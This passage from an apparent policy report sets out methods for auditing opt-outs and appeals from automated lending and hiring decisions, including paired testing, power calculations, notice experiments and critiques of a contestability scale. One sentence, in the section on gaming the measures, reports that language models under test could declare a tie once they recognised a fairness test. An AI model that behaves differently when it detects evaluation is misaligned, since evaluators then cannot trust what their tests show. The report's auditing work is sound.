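| Outcome by route | Approvals, and later repayment or job performance | Deployer |
| Later penalties | Changes in credit limits, shifts or promotions over the next year | Deployer; some affected people |
| Reversal rate | Appeals that change the decision, fully or partly | Deployer or outside appeal body |
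| Loss repaired | What the person lost and what she got back | Affected person |

Some of these measurements are easy to get wrong. A log can show that a page loaded, but not that anyone read the notice on it, so the auditor has to ask people. An average waiting time that covers only finished cases leaves out the slowest ones, which are still open. A lender knows what it paid Ruth after her appeal, but not that she spent 600 euros on van hire.

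Without the deployer's help, an outsider can measure how much effort it takes to refuse, and can measure some completion rates and waiting times by submitting requests. This helps explain why most existing audits concentrate on forms.

### Audits of data opt-outs

The most useful examples of how to test refusal come from audits of data opt-outs, which let people stop a company from selling or sharing their personal data. Because these audits don't test opt-outs from automated decisions, their results can't show how many people can refuse a scoring model.

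In *Good Luck Opting Out*, Kraczon and Sherman (2026) looked for manipulative design in the opt-outs of 38 companies. They published the study in May for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. The sample was 15 data brokers (companies that collect and sell people's data), 13 social media and other large technology companies, six surveillance technology vendors and four dating apps. They drew up 24 criteria from research, state laws and regulators' guidance. Working separately, each author went through every company's opt-out in a clean browser session and stopped just before submitting the request. They saved screenshots and compared notes at the end.

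They found eight patterns, all of which could also appear in an opt-out from a decision:

| Pattern | Companies | Possible equivalent for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy form without a specific opt-out from sale and sharing | 6 | A general enquiry form with no option to refuse the model |
| No clear link to the opt-out | At least 15 (homepage), at least 17 (privacy policy) | An opt-out that the application form never mentions |
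| Several separate forms | At least 15 | One form for the lender's model and another for the bureau's score |
| Unclear or deceptive statements about what the opt-out does | At least 14 | An officer who still sees the score |
| Confusing or misleading language | More than 20 | A warning that refusal "may affect processing" |
| Login or payment required | At least 11 | An opt-out only for existing customers |
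| Design that hides important information | Many | A waiting time that appears only after the applicant refuses |
| Preselected options | 4 | Consent to scoring that is already ticked |

On the dating app Bumble, for example, a switch labelled "Do not sell or share my personal information" was off by default, so Bumble could sell or share the data. HireVue, a video interview company also in the sample, gave only Californians an email address for opting out of the sale and sharing of applicants' data. Opting out would not have let anyone avoid an automated assessment.

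Kraczon and Sherman chose companies whose data practices could put people at particular risk, so their counts don't show how common these patterns are at other companies. Some companies may also have had fewer practices to let users opt out of. Meta, for example, told Gizmodo that it does not sell users' information. The researchers never submitted a request, so they could not see how a company would handle one.

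For *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024), Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues tried to opt out at 330 websites covered by California's privacy law in March 2024, counted the clicks each request took, and followed the replies for two months. They could not submit a request at 37 websites (11.2%), for reasons such as broken pages or demands to phone or log in. At another 48 (14.5%), the request remained unfinished or its status was unclear. The other 245 websites resolved the request.

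Even a confirmed opt-out request may change nothing. In *PrivAudit*, Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026) compared what 998 websites promised with what they did. They visited each site with and without Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks sites not to sell or share the visitor's data, and counted the cookies used for targeted advertising. Among sites that were covered by the law and claimed to honour the signal, 39% set at least as many of these cookies with the signal as without it. Dawoud and colleagues caution that this alone does not prove a violation, but it does show which sites to examine more closely. An auditor could check a lender in a similar way by searching the model's logs for people who had opted out of it.

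AI could make such audits cheaper. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested an AI agent that examined how data brokers handle people's requests to see their own data, and compared its findings with human labels for 100 websites. The best version, which used GPT-5, matched the labels 86.7% of the time but found only 74.4% of the manipulative patterns that people had marked. These figures exclude websites where the agent could not finish, for instance because a CAPTCHA blocked it. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should still have a person check a sample of the sites where an agent finds no manipulative patterns.

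People also need practice at this. Sun and colleagues' two human raters had an agreement score of 0.52 on their first 20 websites, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their disagreements, the score was 0.74 on the next 20. Auditors who count "confusing" notices should therefore agree on examples beforehand, or their totals will partly reflect who did the counting.

### Matched applicants

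Paired testing can show whether people who refuse an AI system are treated worse. Researchers have long used it to detect discrimination, by sending an employer two applications that match except for one characteristic, such as race. NELP, an American workers' rights group, calls it an underused tool for finding bias in hiring. To test an opt-out, an auditor would create two equally qualified applicants, randomly choose which one opts out, and record which the employer calls back.

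She needs many applicants, because callbacks depend heavily on luck. Suppose employers call back 20% of those who accept the software, and she wants to detect a fall to 15% among those who refuse. She wants 80% power, which means that she would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. She also tests at the 5% level, which means that if refusal made no difference, she would wrongly report one in 20 times. If she compares two separate groups, the number of testers in each is:

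n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85] ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The required number of testers grows quickly as the effect shrinks, so detecting a fall from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 in each group.

Sending both members of a pair to the same vacancy can reduce the number of applications needed, because it removes some of the differences between employers. The auditor then uses McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which one applicant gets a callback and the other does not. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) explains how to calculate sample sizes for this test. Suppose only the applicant who accepted the software gets a callback in 9% of pairs, and only the one who refused does in 4%. The gap is still five percentage points, but the auditor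 needs only about 410 pairs, or 820 applications instead of 1,800.

If applicants who opt out get fewer callbacks, the employer might be penalising them for opting out, or its recruiters might be stricter than its software. An auditor can separate these explanations by adding a third group of applicants who go to a recruiter for an unrelated reason, such as a random check. If this group does as badly as those who opted out, recruiters are stricter with everyone. If only those who opted out do badly, the employer is probably holding the refusal against them.

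Few employers have hundreds of similar vacancies, so most paired tests would have to combine many employers and could not show whether any particular one was at fault. Testing lenders is harder, because applying for credit under an invented identity may be fraud. Invented people can also distort the results. In Tran and colleagues' study, 51 websites resolved the request by saying they had no record of the fictional customer.

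A cooperative deployer can avoid both problems. It could remove the names from 900 old applications and have officers decide them again, with a note on a random half saying that the applicant had refused the model. A sizeable difference in decisions between the halves would be evidence of a penalty for refusing, as long as the officers did not guess the purpose of the test.

### Why do so few people refuse?

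People who do not opt out may be content with the model, unaware of the offer or afraid to use it. The deployer can begin to separate these explanations by showing different notices to applicants at random. Suppose it gets these results:

| Notice | Opt out |
|---|---|
| Offer in the terms and conditions | 1% |
| Offer beside the "apply" button | 5% |
| The same, with a promise that nobody judging the application will see the choice | 9% |

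Moving the offer raised uptake by four percentage points, so at least that many people would have refused earlier had they noticed it. The promise added another four points, which suggests that those people had feared a penalty. The other 91% may be content, but some may not believe the promise, and others may be unable to wait for an officer. A fourth notice guaranteeing a decision within five days could test for this last group. With 1,000 people per notice, the deployer could reliably detect differences as large as those in the table.

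The promise has to be true, or the experiment misleads the people it is supposed to protect. The promise could also alarm people who had never thought about penalties, so the auditor should ask some applicants, including some who accepted the model, why they chose as they did.

The auditor would learn much less from asking people whether they like having an opt-out. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment favoured systems with an appeal even though the descriptions gave no information about how well it worked, so an employer might please applicants just as much with an appeal that never succeeds.

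The same experiment can help detect later penalties. An auditor can compare the groups that saw different notices, because they differ only by chance. Comparing people who opted out with people who didn't would be misleading, because they may differ in income or many other ways. Suppose that within a year the lender cuts the credit limits of 10% of those who saw the first notice and 10.4% of those who saw the second. Only four in every 100 people changed their choice because of the notice, so the extra 0.4 percentage points imply that refusal raised those people's risk of a cut by about 10 percentage points. This assumes that the notice affected credit limits only by changing who opted out.

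An auditor would need about 90,000 people in each group to detect even a penalty this large. At most deployers, it would be more practical to check which staff and models have access to the record of a refusal, and whether any of them use it.

### Testing the alternative route under pressure

An alternative route can work well for a few people and fail when many use it. The auditor can test this by having the deployer send a month's opt-outs to the queue in one week, using old cases so that no real applicant waits longer. The test should happen in the busiest season and without warning, and the auditor should record how many decisions arrive too late to be useful.

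Late decisions do more harm than an average waiting time suggests. In the earlier lending example, 500 people opted out, which cut the wrongful refusals among them from 60 to 40. Now suppose 100 of the 500 decisions come after the applicant's deadline, and 80 of those applicants would have repaid but miss out on the loan. The officers wrongly refuse 32 of the other 400 (8%, as before), so 112 applicants who would have repaid go without a loan, 52 more than under the model. Under these assumptions, 28 late decisions in 500 are enough to cancel the benefit of opting out.

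Fast reviews are no use if officers don't read the files, so the auditor should also plant mistakes. She could add 100 files that each contain a known error, such as a closed loan listed as open, along with documents that prove the error. The share that officers catch shows whether they are reviewing the evidence or repeating the score. She should also include some files that were correctly refused, because an officer who approved everything would seem to catch every mistake.

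One successful test is not enough, because small differences in the set-up can change the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports tests of five language models on decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. A candidate's position in a list had the largest effect, and no demographic difference remained significant in any format after statistical correction. The paper recommends using several formats and a planted control, which is a case with a known effect that a working test should detect. For an opt-out, the auditor should test the website, the phone line and any job board or broker through which people apply. She should also plant a broken opt-out to check that her method can detect it.

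### How deployers could game the measures

A deployer can improve its figures without helping anyone, often by changing whom it counts. Tran and colleagues resolved 74% of the 330 requests they attempted. The rate would have been 84% if they had counted only the requests they managed to submit, and 58% if they had counted only explicit confirmations of success. A deployer with a broken form could report the 84% and leave out everyone who was unable to submit a request.

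Other measures have similar weaknesses:

- **Completion:** The deployer records people who give up as having "withdrawn" their applications.
- **Waiting time:** It starts the clock when an officer opens the file, or counts an automatic reply as a decision.
- **Outcome by route:** It steers strong applicants towards the human route, so that the route appears generous.
- **Reversal rate:** It refuses more people at first and approves them when they complain, or discourages everyone except those with obvious cases.
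- **Loss repaired:** It counts only the losses that people claimed.

The auditor can prevent most of these tricks by choosing a random group of applicants before they see the notice and following all of them to the end, so that people who give up still count in the figures. She can also have independent reviewers decide a random sample of refusals again, including those that nobody appealed. This would show how many wrongly refused people never complain, which most appeals data leave out. The reviewers could find false records and misapplied rules, but they could not tell who would have repaid. A lender could learn that only by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random.

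A deployer might also recognise the auditor's test cases and treat them better. In the tests of language models, a model could declare a tie if it identified a comparison as a fairness test, so the researchers based their estimates on disguised comparisons. The auditor's test cases should likewise look like ordinary ones, and the auditor should compare their waiting times with those of real applicants. If test cases take two days and real ones take 20, the deployer has probably recognised them.

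### The contestability assessment scale

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler approach, a questionnaire that produces a single score from 0 to 1. An organisation rates its own system on eight properties, divides each rating by the maximum, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products.

| Property | Weight | Requirement for full marks |
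|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that is understandable by design |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | End users can contest, not only experts |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed logs that outsiders can consult |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Any safeguard against harmful decisions |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Regular improvement in response to feedback |
| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit |
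| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten features, such as deadlines and free appeals |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | Top ratings from users on ten statements |

The questionnaire works well as a checklist because it covers practical details that designers may forget, such as appeals in several languages and updates on a pending case. The total score is much less useful, because a system can make up for having no appeals with high marks elsewhere. Moreira and colleagues give 0.551 to a hypothetical radiology system that patients cannot contest. A system that nobody could contest would lose the marks for openness and ease but could still score 0.81.

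Explanations also carry more weight than results. Replacing a complex model with one that is understandable by design adds 0.15 to a system's score. Guaranteeing that nobody will suffer for contesting a decision adds 0.007, and so does publishing the success rate of past appeals, even if that rate is zero. In one example, a loan system receives the full score for safeguards although it has no guarantee against retaliation. Moreira and colleagues print a total of 0.44 for that system, but its components add up to 0.51.

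The scale has no item for opting out before a decision, and it does not measure uptake, reversal rates or repaired losses. This is surprising because Moreira and colleagues' own mathematical definition of contestability includes the success rate of the least successful group. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and allow users to add properties or change the weights within their order of priority. But different weights would not solve the main problem, which is that the scale adds the properties together, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. The appeals model multiplies its terms (a × w × r), so the result is zero if nobody appeals, nobody wins or winning repairs nothing.

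### A rule for risk assessments

As an illustration, a risk assessor could first estimate the harm as if nobody could avoid or contest the system, then subtract only the reduction that these measurements support, using the cautious end of each estimate. If nobody has measured something the calculation needs, she would subtract nothing. If the measurements show that an opt-out causes more wrongful refusals than it prevents, as in the example with 100 late decisions, she would add the difference.

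Suppose a lender wants its appeals process to count as a safeguard. Independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of the loan applications it refused and find 100 that were wrongly refused, but only 12 of those applicants had appealed. The auditor also submits 100 test appeals against refusals caused by a known error, and the lender reverses 70. According to records of past appeals, people who win recover at least 80% of their loss.

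| Quantity | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 12% | 7% |
| Justified appeals that succeed | 70% | 60% |
| Loss repaired | 80% | 80% |
| Harm removed | 6.7% | 3.4% |

The cautious figures for the first two rows are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because each sample has only 100 cases. If the lender wrongly refuses 1,200 people, the assessor would count the harm as about 1,160 uncorrected refusals. The assessor could count less harm if the lender tested more cases or got more of the wrongly refused people to appeal.

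A rule that gives no credit for an unmeasured opt-out will sometimes be too harsh, because the opt-out may be preventing harm that nobody has recorded. But the deployer holds most of the records and can earn the credit by opening them to an auditor. If a written policy were enough to get credit, the deployer would have little reason to find out whether the policy worked. Under the rule, a US agency that only marked its appeal process as "established" in the federal inventory would get no credit for it.

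A small deployer, such as a landlord with 50 applicants a year, will never have enough opt-outs for a precise estimate. Landlords that use the same product could combine their results on how many people notice and complete the opt-out, since those depend largely on the product's design. They could not combine waiting times, because each landlord staffs its own alternative route. If several landlords shared one team of reviewers, an auditor could test that team once for all of them.

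The credit should also expire. If the lender dismisses half its credit officers or replaces its model, last year's measurements no longer describe the choice applicants have. The assessor should then withdraw the credit until someone repeats the tests.
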